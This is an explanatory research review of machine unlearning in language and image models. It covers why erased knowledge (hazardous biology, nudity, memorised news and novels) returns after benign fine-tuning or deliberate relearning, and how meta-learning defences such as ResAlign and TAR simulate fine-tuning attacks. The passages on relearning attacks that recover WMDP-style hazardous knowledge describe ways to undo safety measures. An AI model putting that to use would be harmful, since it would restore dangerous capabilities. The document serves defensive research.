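# Making machine unlearning robust to unseen fine-tuning configurations

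## Unlearning, and how later fine-tuning undoes it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses some chosen knowledge or behaviour while keeping the rest. Developers use it when someone demands the deletion of personal data or copyrighted text, when a language model contains too much information about building weapons, or when an image model produces nudity or copies an artist's style. Retraining a large model from scratch without the offending data instead usually costs too much.

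Users and companies usually fine-tune an unlearned model, training it a little further on their own data. This often brings back the removed knowledge, sometimes even when the new data are unrelated to it. Developers do not know how that later training will go, so a useful unlearning method has to keep the knowledge from returning even under training runs its designers never tried.

### The aim and the usual objective

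*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard definition of unlearning for language models. The training data are split into a forget set $D_f$, whose influence must be removed, and a retain set $D_r$, which holds everything else. Unlearning succeeds if the model then behaves like one trained on $D_r$ alone. In small experiments, researchers have enough compute to train that second model and use it as a control.

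The definition fits poorly when nobody can list the forget set. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) point out in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that an image model may have learned nudity or a painting style from a large and unknown portion of its training images. Hazardous knowledge poses much the same problem, because the developer has samples of the topic but no full list of the documents the model learned it from.

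Most methods fine-tune the model on a sum of two losses, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, write as

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \gamma\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. The retain loss $\ell_r$, often the ordinary next-word prediction loss, preserves performance on the retain set, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two losses. Both losses depend only on the current weights, so the objective doesn't account for how later training might change them.

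The simplest forget loss is the ordinary prediction loss with its sign reversed, so that training raises the error on forget data (gradient ascent). Zhang and colleagues show why this goes wrong: the reversed loss has no lower bound, each step can go on moving the outputs after the model has forgotten the material, and the model soon writes gibberish on every subject. Their replacement, negative preference optimization (NPO), borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. NPO treats the forget data as worse answers and supplies no better ones:

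$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\log\!\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The ratio $r$ is the probability that the current model gives to the forget-set answer $y$, divided by the probability that the original model gave it, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The gradient equals the gradient used in gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This factor equals 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable, so the unlearning updates shrink too.

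Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains a language model to move its internal activations on forget-set text towards $c\mathbf{u}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ is a random unit vector drawn once and $c$ is a constant (*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, 2025). A second loss term keeps the activations on retain-set text close to those of the original model. After training, when the model processes a passage on a forgotten topic, its later layers receive something close to noise.

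Text-to-image diffusion models start from random noise and remove a predicted part of it, step by step, until an image remains. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, takes its training target from a frozen copy of the original model. At step $t$ the copy predicts the noise twice, once with the concept as its prompt (call this prediction $n_c$) and once with no prompt ($n_0$). ESD then fine-tunes the model so that its own prediction for the concept matches the following target, in which the positive number $s$ sets the strength of the erasure:

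$$n_0 - s\,(n_c - n_0).$$

The bracketed term is the direction in which a word such as "Van Gogh" moves the image at step $t$, and the minus sign steers the model in the opposite direction. The ESD-x variant changes only the cross-attention weights, through which the prompt acts on the image. ESD-u changes the other weights, so it affects the concept even when the prompt does not name it. "Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" (2023) claimed that removing a concept from the parameters made the model "safe to distribute", but later experiments have not supported this.

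### How researchers measure forgetting

Three measures recur in this literature.

- WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced, consists of 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material, because publishing the dangerous material would itself be a hazard. Guessing gives 25%, and good unlearning brings accuracy down towards that figure.
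- MUSE covers two bodies of text, BBC news articles (MUSE-News) and the Harry Potter novels (MUSE-Books). Its verbatim-memorisation score compares the model's continuation of a passage with the true one. A separate score tests whether the model can answer questions about the content.
- For image models, the inappropriate rate (IP) is the share of images, generated from a fixed set of prompts, that a detector marks as harmful. The figures below concern sexual content only.

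### What makes up a fine-tuning configuration

A fine-tuning run repeats one kind of update,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g\big(\nabla L(\theta_t; B_t)\big),$$

where $B_t$ is a batch of data, $L$ the loss, $g$ the rule by which the optimiser turns a gradient into a step, and $\eta_t$ the learning rate at step $t$. A fine-tuning configuration is everything that fixes such a run. Its parts act on the weights in different ways:

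- The data determine, together with the loss, which way the gradient points. Batch size affects how much that direction varies from step to step.
- The loss can change the direction on identical data. Image models, for example, can train on the plain denoising loss or on a "prior-preserving" one, which adds a term that keeps the model's existing idea of a class (dogs in general, when the user wants one particular dog).
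- The optimiser reshapes the step. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so weights with tiny gradients hardly move. Adam divides by a running estimate of each gradient's size and moves such weights about as far as the rest.
- The learning rate sets the length of each step, and the schedule changes that length over the run. A rate of $10^{-5}$ is ordinary for Adam and may barely move a large model under SGD, so the number means little without the optimiser.
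- The number of steps limits how far the weights can travel in total.
- The choice of trainable parameters limits where they can go. Full-parameter fine-tuning may move every weight. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition $BA$ of low rank, so that the model computes with $W+BA$ and can change only in a few directions per matrix.

Published tests differ on nearly all of these settings. By default, *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) updates all parameters for 200 steps with a batch size of 1. Wang and colleagues fine-tune language models with batches of 10 or 64 until accuracy on the new task stops improving. Both groups use the term "downstream fine-tuning" for these different procedures.

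### Benign fine-tuning and deliberate relearning

Benign fine-tuning uses data unrelated to the forgotten material and is not intended to recover it. Relearning uses some of the forgotten data, or similar data, to test how easily the knowledge returns. An attacker would do the same to recover it. Papers use these terms differently. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) counts any dataset as benign if it shares no examples with the target data, even if it covers the same topic.

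A company that keeps its weights private and sells fine-tuning through an interface can inspect the customer's data. It can also run unlearning again on the fine-tuned model before serving it, as Li, Pan and colleagues propose. Once the weights are public, the developer can do neither. Hobbyists adapt image models to their pets or favourite styles with whatever software they like, and the developer never sees the data or the settings. An attacker's settings are no easier to predict, because the attacker can try many learning rates and keep whichever works. Li, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their unlearning method, CUT, which steers activations much as RMU does, fails to prevent relearning in open models.

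Developers may also undo their own unlearning. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) note in *Unstable Unlearning* that developers often update image models in steps, some adding concepts and others removing them. In their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, fine-tuning on seemingly unrelated images brought erased concepts back.

### How much comes back

Li, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned each of five unlearned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on subsets of DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB, two image collections they regard as benign. The five versions use ESD, SafeGen, AdvUnlearn (which trains the erasure against adversarial prompts), and two variants of LCFDSD (a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning harder). The original model has an IP of 0.360. The values below are averages over three runs.

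| Method | IP before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.298 |
| ESD | 0.068 | 0.166 | 0.221 |
| LCFDSD-NG | 0.079 | 0.224 | 0.247 |
| SafeGen | 0.120 | 0.315 | 0.334 |
| LCFDSD-LT | 0.183 | 0.247 | 0.283 |

After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, AdvUnlearn lost about four-fifths of the reduction it had achieved. A different detector, run on a different set of prompts, shows a similar pattern, with AdvUnlearn's score rising from 0.003 to 0.123, compared with 0.185 for the original model. DiffusionDB may do more damage because it consists of images that users made with Stable Diffusion, so training on it pulls the model back towards its old outputs. The table can't confirm or rule out this conjecture.

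Language models show the same fragility, with an even larger spread between datasets. Wang and colleagues applied NPO to models that had memorised the MUSE texts, and then fine-tuned them on six ordinary tasks. The verbatim-memorisation scores were:

| Fine-tuning data | MUSE-News | MUSE-Books |
|---|---|---|
| None (after NPO) | 2.53 | 0.00 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 3.63 | 1.61 |
| AGNews (topics of news articles) | 13.96 | 1.39 |
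| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 32.54 | 8.58 |
| QQP (paraphrased questions) | 33.46 | 9.57 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35.38 | 9.69 |
| WinoGrande (which noun a pronoun refers to) | 57.27 | 2.86 |
| Model before unlearning | 58.40 | 99.80 |

Fine-tuning on WinoGrande restored nearly all of the memorised news but almost none of the novels' wording. AGNews, the only news dataset, did little to undo the unlearning of news, so similarity of topic poorly predicts relearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes the relearning to syntax. The table cannot isolate the effect of the data, though, because each run continued until its own task converged and the learning rate could differ between tasks. The apparent amount of relearning also depends on the measure. On MUSE-Books, the question-answering score was 59.4 before unlearning and 0 after it, then rose to between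 32 and 38 after fine-tuning on each of the six tasks, even where the verbatim score hardly moved.

On WMDP's biology questions, the original Zephyr-7B model in the same study answers 64% correctly. RMU cut this to 32% and NPO to 48%. During benign fine-tuning, accuracy averaged over the six tasks and three points in each run rose to 58% for RMU and 53% for NPO, so RMU's average was higher even though it had initially lowered accuracy more. Deliberate relearning was faster, with a single pass over 60 forget-set examples bringing the RMU model to 64% and the NPO model to 63%. Recovery was less complete with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the base. NPO took its accuracy from 72% to 27%, and benign fine-tuning brought it back only to 39% on average.

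Deliberate relearning also works on image models. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that light fine-tuning restored objects erased by ESD and by UCE, another concept-erasure method, with high visual fidelity. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes an attempt to restore Van Gogh's style with 100 steps of LoRA training on images generated by the original model. Afterwards, ESD, UCE and two other methods suppressed the style in between 1.5% and 18.5% of test images, while AdvUnlearn suppressed it in 72.5%, down from 92% before the training.

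### Why it comes back

One explanation is that unlearning suppresses knowledge without removing it. The MUSE-News result is strong evidence for this, because no model could learn BBC articles from WinoGrande's pronoun puzzles. If the articles return almost word for word, the weights still held them. This is unsurprising given NPO's design, since its gradient fades once the answer becomes improbable, even if the knowledge remains in the weights. The evidence is weaker for nudity, because the benign image sets include human figures, and a model with a general knowledge of anatomy might rebuild some of the ability from them.

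If fine-tuning on the forget set restores a model's accuracy, that alone doesn't show that the knowledge survived unlearning. A model that had never seen the data would also learn something from the fine-tuning, so the result should be compared with that of a model retrained without the data. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on retain data. Depending on the learning rate, this lowered the accuracy of the language model Yi-6B on forget data from 78.9% to between 71% and 66%. One pass of fine-tuning over the forget set restored it to about 77%. The researchers conclude, with support from measurements of the activations, that the representations had survived.

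*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) includes such a control and exposes remaining knowledge without fine-tuning. The test reorders the options in multiple-choice questions that an unlearned model gets wrong. On ScienceQA, unlearned models answered 25% of these questions correctly in every new order, compared with 6% for a retrained model. On MMBench, the figures were 9% and 7%, so this kind of suppression is not universal.

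Li, Pan and colleagues had reason to believe that CUT did more than change the model's outputs. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations recovered the hazardous answers at little better than chance, and an automated prompt attack that broke the original model in under 50 steps failed against the unlearned model after 2,500. CUT still did not withstand relearning. Xu and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning restored knowledge that prompting and compression of the weights did not. Passing tests that change the weights little or not at all is therefore weak evidence that unlearning will survive fine-tuning.

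Fine-tuning on unrelated data may revive suppressed knowledge by reversing the erasure, because the erased knowledge shares structure with other knowledge in the model. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) tested this explanation in networks simple enough to show which weights encode which logical clause. The alternative was that fine-tuning changes the weights at random until the erased clause becomes readable again. The weights moved almost entirely along the line of the original erasure, which favours reversal. Wang and colleagues found a weaker reversal in a full-size model, where the fine-tuning update after NPO had a cosine of −0.41 with the unlearning update, so it pointed partly in the opposite direction.

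*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why later fine-tuning undoes unlearning. A gradient step on one text also changes the probabilities of others. If the new data are more strongly coupled to answers that contain the forgotten knowledge than to answers that lack it, each step makes the answers containing it more likely. The theory covers only knowledge that a model acquired through fine-tuning, which includes the BBC articles in MUSE-News but would exclude hazardous biology learned in pre-training.

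The other leading explanation, a conjecture by Li, Gu and colleagues, is that ordinary unlearning makes the model safe at one point in weight space but leaves unsafe weights close by, so a small update from benign data can reach them. The training settings make this plausible. Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The benign fine-tuning in the table of IP values took 200 steps at the same rate, and on DiffusionDB it undid about half of ESD's effect. The direction of the update also matters, as does the steepness of the loss around the unlearned weights, which work on flat loss surfaces tries to reduce.

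Robustness also depends on which weights the unlearning changed. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 50 images was enough to revive the concept of a golf ball erased with ESD-u, and that ESD-x was about four times as robust. It attributes this to ordinary fine-tuning updating the same weights that ESD-u edits. Freezing the edited weights would give little protection, however. They stayed frozen in the Van Gogh experiment, and the added LoRA matrices still brought the style back.

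Suppression and closeness may both hold in the same model, but they suggest different remedies. Suppression suggests removing the knowledge, and closeness suggests making the region around the unlearned weights safe.

### Robust to one configuration, fragile to another

$A(\theta, C)$ denotes the weights that result from fine-tuning $\theta$ under configuration $C$. A developer wants the forgotten knowledge to stay absent from $A(\theta, C)$ for every $C$ that a user might plausibly choose. An experiment can cover only a few configurations, and success on those does not guarantee success on the rest.

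The baseline results already include failures of this kind. AdvUnlearn has the lowest IP of the five methods after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ and the second highest after DiffusionDB, with otherwise identical default settings. A team that tested NPO on MUSE-News with SST-2 alone would have seen the verbatim score rise by about one point and might have called the method robust. AdvUnlearn also kept most of its effect against a deliberate attempt to restore Van Gogh's style, but lost most of its effect on nudity after fine-tuning on benign images. These two experiments show that a method can withstand an attack in one setting and still fail under harmless use in another. They differ in concept, learning rate, number of steps and trainable parameters, so they do not show which difference mattered.

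Methods that prepare a model for later fine-tuning have the same problem during training. They simulate fine-tuning with a chosen configuration, called the proxy configuration. Li, Gu and colleagues warn that if the proxy is fixed, the model may overfit to it and resist little besides that kind of fine-tuning. Only tests on held-out configurations, which were not used in the unlearning, can reveal this. A method's cross-configuration generalisation is the extent to which its robustness carries over to these held-out configurations.

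## Simulating later fine-tuning during unlearning

A developer can simulate later fine-tuning during unlearning. At each unlearning step, the program copies the model, fine-tunes the copy for a few steps and checks how much of the unlearned behaviour has returned. It then adjusts the original weights so that less would return, and discards the copy. The simulated fine-tuning is the inner loop, and the unlearning update that uses its result is the outer loop.

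### The two-level objective

Li, Gu and colleagues built ResAlign, a method of this kind for image models. It minimises

$$L_h(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta\,\big[L_h(A(\theta,C)) - L_h(\theta)\big].$$

The harmful loss $L_h$ is a forget loss on unsafe images, and $R$ is a retain loss on benign prompts. $A(\theta,C)$ again denotes the weights after fine-tuning under configuration $C$, so the bracket measures the harm that fine-tuning brings back. The problem has two levels because computing the loss involves a second training run.

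Collecting terms puts a weight of $1-\beta$ on the harm now and $\beta$ on the harm after fine-tuning. At $\beta=1$ the harm now drops out, which works badly in practice. With $\beta=0.9$, Li, Gu and colleagues measured an IP of 0.017 after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ and 0.061 after DiffusionDB, compared with 0.160 and 0.241 at $\beta=1$. A very small $\beta$ also did poorly (0.094 and 0.181 at $\beta=0.1$), because the simulated run then has little weight.

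*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach to the harm a model can do before any fine-tuning. Its method for language models, TAR, first applies an ordinary unlearning step and then trains against simulated attacks. Without the first step, the model correctly answered 47% of WMDP's biosecurity questions before any fine-tuning, compared with 28% for the full method. After fine-tuning attacks, both versions averaged about 35%. A model can therefore resist fine-tuning attacks and still reveal hazardous knowledge without being attacked.

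### Where the idea came from

The inner and outer loops come from meta-learning, which trains a model's starting weights so that the model can learn a new task in a few steps. Robust unlearning instead aims for starting weights that make one particular task hard to learn.

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson and Mitchell, 2022) proposed this reversal under the name "task blocking". Its algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), largely prevented a small BERT-style language model from being adapted to identify people's gender, but left it able to classify their professions. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest, since the blocked task was simple classification and the model did not write text. MLAC's outer loss was the attacker's training loss with the sign reversed, and that choice caused problems in later methods.

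SOPHON (Deng et al., 2024) extended the approach to image classifiers and small diffusion models. It alternates between updates that preserve ordinary performance and updates that suppress fine-tuning on the restricted data.

Neither method was designed for large language models that generate text, so Tamirisa and colleagues adapted both to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Other subjects" covers general-knowledge questions outside the restricted field, and the last column is the average over 26 fine-tuning attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other fields.

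| Field | Model | Other subjects, before attack | WMDP, before attack | WMDP, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Original | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | MLAC, adapted | 49.1 | 31.2 | 50.6 |
| | SOPHON, adapted | 27.2 | 24.0 | 28.3 |
| Chemistry | Original | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| | MLAC, adapted | 47.8 | 29.9 | 33.6 |
| | SOPHON, adapted | 23.3 | 26.2 | 26.1 |
| Cybersecurity | Original | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
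| | MLAC, adapted | 36.0 | 26.6 | 35.1 |
| | SOPHON, adapted | 24.4 | 24.6 | 30.4 |

SOPHON's training wrecked the model. Its WMDP figures look good both before and after the attacks, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to about the 25% that guessing would give. MLAC lost between 18 and 32 points on other subjects, and the attacks still recovered much of the biosecurity knowledge. A competing team adapted both methods for these tests, and the original designers might have done better.

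For image models, Zheng and Yeh's IMMA (2024) used two-level training to stop people from teaching a model certain concepts without permission, such as someone's face or an artist's style. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang et al., 2024) applied two-level training to unlearning. At each outer step, its algorithm samples part of the forget set, fine-tunes a copy of the model on it for $M$ steps, and computes a "meta" loss on the fine-tuned copy. When the unlearning method is ESD, the algorithm adds the gradient of this loss to the usual unlearning gradient. UCE computes its edit with a formula and needs no training, so the meta training comes after the edit.

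The meta loss rewards two outcomes. The fine-tuned copy should still be bad at the forgotten concept, and it should also have become worse at related benign concepts. Gao and colleagues give the example of "skin", which a model may retain and which makes "nudity" easier to relearn. For one inner step of size $\tau$, they show that the loss is approximately

$$-L(\theta;D_{FT}) + \tau\,\|g_f\|^2 + \tau\zeta\, g_f^{\top} g_r.$$

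Here $D_{FT}$ is the sampled forget data, $L$ is the ordinary denoising loss, $g_f$ and $g_r$ are its gradients on the forget and retain data, and $\zeta$ is a constant. Minimising the middle term shrinks the forget gradient, so relearning starts slowly. Minimising the last term pushes the two gradients in opposing directions. Training the model on the forgotten concept then also damages its benign abilities, an effect Gao and colleagues call self-destruction.

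This is a trap for attackers, and it may do little about harmless fine-tuning, where nobody follows the forget gradient on purpose. Li, Gu and colleagues tested both methods under benign fine-tuning. IMMA's IP was 0.075 after DreamBench++ and 0.132 after DiffusionDB, while Meta-Unlearning's was 0.113 and 0.152. ESD alone had reached 0.166 and 0.221, so both methods helped, but ResAlign did better than either. Li, Gu and colleagues attribute ResAlign's advantage to a more accurate gradient and to sampling many configurations. Meta-Unlearning also simulates fine-tuning on forget data, whereas the test used benign images. The comparison cannot show which of these three differences mattered most.

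### The hypergradient

To lower the harm after fine-tuning, the outer loop has to know how a small change in the weights before the run would alter the harm after it. This is the hypergradient. Let the inner loop start at $\theta_0=\theta$ and end at $\theta_T$ after $T$ steps, and let $v$ be the gradient of the harmful loss at $\theta_T$. By the chain rule, the hypergradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L_h(\theta_T) = J^{\top} v, \qquad J=\frac{\partial \theta_T}{\partial \theta_0}.$$

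Computing $v$ is easy. The difficulty lies in the Jacobian $J$, the matrix that records how far each final weight moves when each starting weight moves a little. Suppose the inner loop uses plain gradient descent, $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla L_{FT}(\theta_t)$, where $L_{FT}$ is the fine-tuning loss. Differentiating one such step gives $I-\eta H_t$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ is the Hessian of $L_{FT}$ at $\theta_t$, the matrix of its second derivatives. The whole run multiplies these together:

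$$J=(I-\eta H_{T-1})(I-\eta H_{T-2})\cdots(I-\eta H_0).$$

Each factor determines how much of an earlier change remains after one more step. Where the fine-tuning loss curves upwards, gradient descent moves different starting points towards the same minimum, so the change shrinks. Where it curves downwards, the change grows.

For a model with a billion weights, a single Hessian would have $10^{18}$ entries, so nobody forms these matrices in practice. Software can instead compute the product of a Hessian and a vector directly, using about as much compute as a few ordinary gradients. It would start from $v$ and work backwards through the run, multiplying by one factor at a time.

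This backward pass needs the weights and intermediate results from every step, so the standard procedure keeps them all in memory. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Li, Gu and colleagues could fit only three steps on one A100 GPU. ResAlign simulates runs of 5 to 30 steps, and TAR simulates 64 steps on a model with eight billion weights, so both approximate $J$.

### The first-order shortcut

The approximation that needs the least compute sets $J=I$. The program computes the gradient of the harmful loss at the end of the simulated run and applies it unchanged to the weights at the start. This assumes that fine-tuning fully preserves every change made to the weights beforehand.

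In TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues write the attacked model as $\theta$ plus a perturbation, and treat the perturbation as a constant when they differentiate. The perturbation actually depends on $\theta$, since a different starting model would have followed a different path. Ignoring this dependence lets the program discard the calculations behind each inner step after taking it.

Li, Gu and colleagues also tried the shortcut in early versions of ResAlign. After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, the model trained with it had an IP of 0.16, compared with 0.07 for the approximation they finally chose. Training took about 50 minutes with the shortcut and 58 without it, too small a saving to justify keeping it.

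They also state that Meta-Unlearning uses this shortcut, but Gao and colleagues, who designed it, write that they propagate gradients through the inner step itself, using automatic differentiation. The confusion may come from their phrase "first-order approximation", which they use for the expansion of the meta loss given above. The exact gradient of the penalty $\tau\|g_f\|^2$ is $2\tau H_f g_f$, where $H_f$ is the Hessian of the loss on the forget data. Setting $J=I$ would produce only $\tau H_f g_f$, which would weaken the defence by halving the intended push towards a small forget gradient.

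### The implicit shortcut

ResAlign replaces the simulated run, for the purpose of differentiation only, with a problem whose solution is easier to differentiate. Li, Gu and colleagues reason that fine-tuning usually moves a pre-trained image model only a short way. They therefore treat the fine-tuned weights as the minimiser of the fine-tuning loss plus a penalty on squared distance from the start:

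$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta'}\; L_{FT}(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2.$$

The constant $\gamma$ controls how far the weights may move, and ResAlign uses $\gamma=1$. The minimum value of this expression, as a function of $\theta$, is called the Moreau envelope of the fine-tuning loss.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla L_{FT}(\theta^*) + \frac{1}{\gamma}(\theta^*-\theta)=0.$$

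This equation ties $\theta^*$ to $\theta$ without describing any path between them. The implicit function theorem allows both sides to be differentiated with respect to $\theta$, provided that the matrix $H+I/\gamma$ is invertible, where $H$ is the Hessian of $L_{FT}$ at $\theta^*$. The result is

$$\Big(H+\frac{1}{\gamma}I\Big)\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\theta}=\frac{1}{\gamma}I, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\theta}=(I+\gamma H)^{-1}.$$

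One inverse matrix at the end point has taken the place of the product of $T$ matrices. Since the inverse is symmetric, the hypergradient $x$ solves the linear system $(I+\gamma H)x=v$. ResAlign solves it approximately by Richardson iteration, a method from 1911, which starts from $x_0=0$ and repeats

$$x_{k+1}=v-\gamma H x_k.$$

ResAlign stops after five repetitions. Each one needs one Hessian-vector product, always at the same end point, so the program doesn't need to store the intermediate models. Memory use still rises from an average of about 24 GB to a peak of 56 GB while computing these products.

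iMAML, an earlier meta-learning method, uses nearly the same derivation but adds the distance penalty to the inner training itself. Its inner loop therefore aims at the minimiser that the formula assumes. ResAlign leaves the simulated fine-tuning alone, which lets it use any fine-tuning loss, but nothing then makes the real end point satisfy the equation.

After explaining that ResAlign's outer loop averages the hypergradients from several simulated runs, Li, Gu and colleagues add that they use a first-order approximation for efficiency, but it is unclear what they approximate. They almost certainly do not mean setting $J=I$, because the Hessian term would then vanish and the Richardson iteration would have nothing to solve, and they explicitly reject that shortcut in their appendix. The remark might refer to the outer step, but the published algorithm only averages the hypergradients there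 and has no derivative left to drop. The appendices do not clear this up, so anyone reimplementing the method would have to consult the released code.

### A one-dimensional example

For a model with a single weight, each method reduces to one number, the fraction of a change in the starting weight that remains after fine-tuning. Take the fine-tuning loss $L_{FT}(\theta)=\tfrac{h}{2}(\theta-a)^2$, where $a$ is the best value for the new task and $h$ is the curvature. Let $v=1$ and $\gamma=1$.

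One step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from $a$ by $1-\eta h$, so the fraction of that distance left after $T$ steps is $(1-\eta h)^T$. With $h=0.5$ and ten steps at a rate of 0.1, this gives $0.95^{10}=0.599$. The implicit formula gives $1/(1+h)=0.667$, which is closer than the first-order shortcut's value of 1.

The five Richardson iterates are 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875. They alternate above and below 0.667, and the error halves each time. The first iterate is the same as the first-order shortcut, and the other four correct it.

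With $h=1.5$ the correct solution of the linear system is 0.4, but the iterates are 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625 and 3.4375. Each error is now 1.5 times as large as the last, so further iterations make the answer worse. The iteration converges only if $\gamma h$ lies between −1 and 1.

| Curvature $h$ | Exact, ten steps at 0.1 | Implicit formula | Five Richardson iterations | First-order shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
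| −0.5 | 1.629 | 2.000 | 1.938 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.599 | 0.667 | 0.688 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.197 | 0.400 | 3.438 | 1 |

A real model has a separate curvature for each direction in weight space, and one steep direction can make the whole hypergradient wrong. For a direction with $h=10$, five iterations return about 9,091, while the correct value is 0.091. Li, Gu and colleagues report that the iteration converges quickly in their models, but they do not report the curvatures. They also clip gradients to stabilise training, which limits the length of a bad hypergradient but does not correct its direction.

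Smaller corrections would make the example converge. For $h=1.5$, averaging each new value with the previous one gives 0.5, 0.375 and 0.406, which approach 0.4. A smaller $\gamma$ also restores convergence, but it changes the problem being solved.

### What the implicit formula leaves out

The implicit formula does not include the learning rate, number of steps or optimiser. These settings affect the answer only by changing the end point, where the program evaluates $v$ and $H$. In the example, they have no effect on the answer because a quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere. When $h=0.5$, a hundred steps at a learning rate of 0.1 leave 0.6% of the original change, but the formula still gives 66.7%.

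Optimisers cause a similar mismatch. At its first step, Adam moves a weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. If the starting weight changes slightly, Adam normally takes the same step, so the full change carries over to the updated weight. One step of SGD that ended at the same point would preserve only part of the change, but the formula gives the same result for both runs.

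The formula also does not account for which parameters are trainable. If fine-tuning freezes a weight, any earlier change to that weight survives in full, but the formula still shrinks or enlarges the change according to the curvature in that direction. The same error arises with LoRA, which prevents fine-tuning from moving the weights in most directions.

The approximation may be inaccurate for ResAlign's own simulated runs, which use learning rates up to $10^{-4}$ and last up to 30 steps. Under plain SGD, a run at both maximums multiplies a change in the starting weights by $(1-0.0001h)^{30}$. This factor lies between 0.997 and 1.003 for every curvature $h$ at which the Richardson iteration converges. The first-order shortcut would therefore be almost exact, whereas the implicit formula with $\gamma=1$ would give 0.667 at $h=0.5$. To match the run, $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.003,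 the learning rate times the number of steps. This calculation assumes constant curvature and does not carry over to Adam, which ResAlign also simulates.

Even so, the implicit version worked better than the first-order one in the comparison on DiffusionDB. This may be because solving the linear system also shrinks the hypergradient along directions where the fine-tuning loss is steep, rather than because the derivative is more accurate. However, the implicit formula turns into the first-order shortcut as $\gamma$ approaches 0, and Li, Gu and colleagues describe ResAlign as stable for $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If ResAlign is stable even close to 0, that stability is hard to reconcile with the gap between 0.16 and 0.07.

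The hypergradient also had little effect by itself. Without varied data and configurations in the simulation, it lowered the IP after DreamBench++ only from 0.227 to 0.183. The narrow range of simulated fine-tuning was therefore probably a bigger obstacle than the quality of the derivative.

### Overfitting to the first simulated steps

A model can overfit even within a single simulated fine-tuning run by resisting only the first few steps. Tamirisa and colleagues encountered this problem while choosing TAR's outer loss.

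TAR checks the model at many points along each inner run. Simulating separate attacks of every length would take too much compute, so TAR treats the weights at intermediate steps as the end points of shorter attacks. It computes the outer loss at some of these steps, for example every fourth one, and sums the gradients. Each check within a run uses the same batch of held-out text, so differences between steps don't come from the choice of examples.

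The obvious choice for the outer loss was MLAC's, which rewards the defender for raising the attacker's cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or part of one). It has no upper limit, so the training could diverge, much as gradient ascent does in ordinary unlearning. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore capped the cross-entropy at its value for a model that gives every token the same probability, which is $\log 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$ for Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

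The cap did not solve the problem. Over 750 outer steps, the defender learned to make the attacker's loss very high at the start of the inner run, but the loss fell quickly after that. The outer loop had found weights that looked badly damaged but could be repaired with a little fine-tuning. A test that stopped after the first few fine-tuning steps would have made this model look robust.

Maximising entropy worked much better. The entropy of the model's prediction is

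$$-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to token $i$. It is highest when all tokens are equally likely, and it doesn't depend on which token is correct. With this outer loss, the defender began by affecting only part of the inner run, but by the end of training the entropy stayed high along all 64 steps.

Tamirisa and colleagues say they chose the entropy loss to keep the attacker's loss curve high and flat, instead of only raising its starting point. Summing the loss over the run could encourage this failure, since a large gain at the early steps can make up for small gains later. But summing cannot fully explain it, because they summed the entropy loss in the same way. Their evidence is a set of training curves for one kind of unlearning, with no proof that entropy must behave better.

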